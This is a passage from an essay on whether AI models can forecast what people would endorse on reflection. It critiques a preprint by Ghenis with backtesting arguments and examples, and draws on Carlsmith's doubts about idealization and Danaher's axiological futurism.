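The reply also treats rises and falls differently. The 5-point rise between 2018 and 2021 was as sudden as the fall and coincided with a larger change in survey method, yet Ghenis counts it as part of the trend. If political campaigns can push acceptance below people's reflective view, they can also push it above, so calling only the falls noise already assumes that reflection leads to more acceptance.

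Forecasts of what people would endorse under abundance and ideal deliberation are harder to test than forecasts of actual opinion, because nobody can survey people in those conditions. If acceptance rises by 2030, the forecast will seem right, but if it falls, someone can still say the world was not yet rich or thoughtful enough. If each result is as likely whether the theory is true or false, then by Bayes' rule neither result changes the theory's probability.

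Ghenis's main evidence about the effect of abundance is that Americans with higher incomes give more liberal answers, with a gap of 24 points between income groups. Ghenis acknowledges that this correlation does not show that rising income changes people's values. Hanson also points out that differences between rich and poor people within a country often fail to predict what happens when the whole country gets richer. For example, rich people save more than poor people, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Huemer notes that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else.

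Ghenis could still make the claim testable by saying now what would count against it. Acceptance below 57 percent in 2030, the bottom of the preprint's range, could count as a failure whatever the politics of that year. The explanation can also be tested on individuals. If abundance makes people more liberal, those who by luck receive a large and lasting rise in income should move further in that direction than similar people who don't. If deliberation makes people more liberal, people in the study group described above should also move that way. Either test could count against the forecast, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for a world without scarcity to run them.

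In the preprint, Ghenis proposes using forecasts to inform democratic decisions, not to decide an AI system's values on their own. Ghenis would forbid using them to override what people say they want unless there is a democratic mandate to do so. That would limit the harm from a bad forecast, but voters would still need some way to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Right about reflection, wrong about history

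A backtest can also give a low score to a model that correctly predicts what people would endorse on reflection. Suppose Fred, in Yudkowsky's other example, kills Steve before Fred's hatred fades. A model that predicted Fred would reject the killing on reflection would be correct, but it would lose points if the tester scored it on what Fred did. A war, a party's change of position or an effective advertising campaign can likewise move a society's opinion away from what its members would endorse on reflection.

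In a hypothetical backtest of 100 issues, opinion on 60 ends up matching what people would endorse after reflection, and opinion on 75 continues its earlier trend. A model that always identifies this idealized endorsement correctly and gives it as the forecast scores 60 percent, while a trend line scores 75 percent. A developer who kept the higher scorer would discard the only one that identifies what people would endorse. Training a model to improve its backtest score could also make it worse at identifying idealized endorsement, by teaching it to imitate the forces that reflection is supposed to filter out.

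The obvious remedy is to use both a forecasting prompt and an idealizing prompt. A good model should often answer the two differently and be able to explain why, so it could forecast accurately without assuming that history always follows reflection. But the tester can score only the forecasts, so even a perfect record would leave the model's answers to the idealizing prompt untested.

A model's explanations may help a little. If a model predicts that a false rumour will move opinion away from what people would endorse on reflection, the tester can check whether the rumour spread and whether people changed their minds again when they learned the truth. As with Fred's diamond, this works best where the error is factual.

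### Whether there is one answer to predict

The argument so far assumes that idealized endorsement is a definite thing that a model could get right or wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it always is. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it, and finds that much depends on how one idealizes the person.

"Full information" may not be a neutral standard, because a being that knew everything would need a mind vastly larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with something the present Carlsmith cannot understand. It is unclear whether this being has seen something precious or has just become someone else.

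The order of experiences may matter too. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist whom the novel would convert has to decide whether proper reflection includes reading it. The altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterward. If what people read first affects their final views, the same person could reach different conclusions through two equally careful processes of reflection.

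Letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't solve this, because they may be torn between methods or choose a bad one. Asking which method they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Almost any process, including brainwashing, could produce someone who approves of it.

Carlsmith does not conclude that reflection is useless, since many different versions of a person's idealized self might agree on some things, such as that torturing cats would be a mistake. Forecasts of idealized endorsement make the most sense on questions like these, where every reasonable method of idealizing gives about the same answer. A tester can look for such agreement by varying parts of the idealizing prompt, such as the order of the arguments, the amount of information and the participants in the imagined discussion.

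If the answers vary, the tester can't tell whether the model is weak or the question has no single answer. If they agree, the model may only be repeating values it learned in training. The check can therefore identify forecasts that are too fragile to use, but it can't confirm the others.

Carlsmith also argues that people remain free to reject their idealized selves. When a friend worried that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that this would be one more fact for the friend to respond to, and that he could decide to become someone else. If Carlsmith is right, even a perfect forecast of what people would endorse on reflection would leave them to choose whether to follow it.

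### Future changes, and forecasting for its own sake

The last premise, that the skill carries over to future changes, would be doubtful even if the others were true. Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* that people usually regard the widening of moral concern to more groups as progress, but that nothing guarantees it will continue. For example, some people firmly reject extending it to artificial beings. A model could have learned from abolition and women's suffrage that moral concern widens, without learning when the widening should stop.

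Published forecasts can also change what they predict. Danaher observes that people who like the idea of a society without privacy can use a forecast of one to argue for new laws, and people who hate the idea can campaign against those laws. This can't happen in a backtest, because people in 1990 never saw the forecast. If developers gave AI systems the values a model predicted, and those systems then influenced their users, the prediction could come true without anyone reflecting on those values, and later surveys would seem to confirm it.

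Forecasting moral opinion can still be worthwhile. Danaher separates how values will change from how they should change, and argues that the first question deserves systematic study of its own. People may want such forecasts because they think today's values are mistaken and hope to see where progress lies, or because they think those values are right and want to protect them. Danaher also complains that many studies of the future imagine great changes in technology but almost none in what people care about.

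Danaher recommends mapping a range of possible moral changes rather than making one precise forecast. People might extend moral concern to new beings or withdraw it from others, change which things they consider good, or rank those things differently. New arguments, machines and sources of energy can all drive such changes. For American opinion on same-sex relations after 2021, a forecaster working this way would have described a continued rise in acceptance, a plateau and a reversal, given each a probability, and listed early signs of each. A tester could score those probabilities against the 2024 survey without deciding which outcome people would endorse on reflection.
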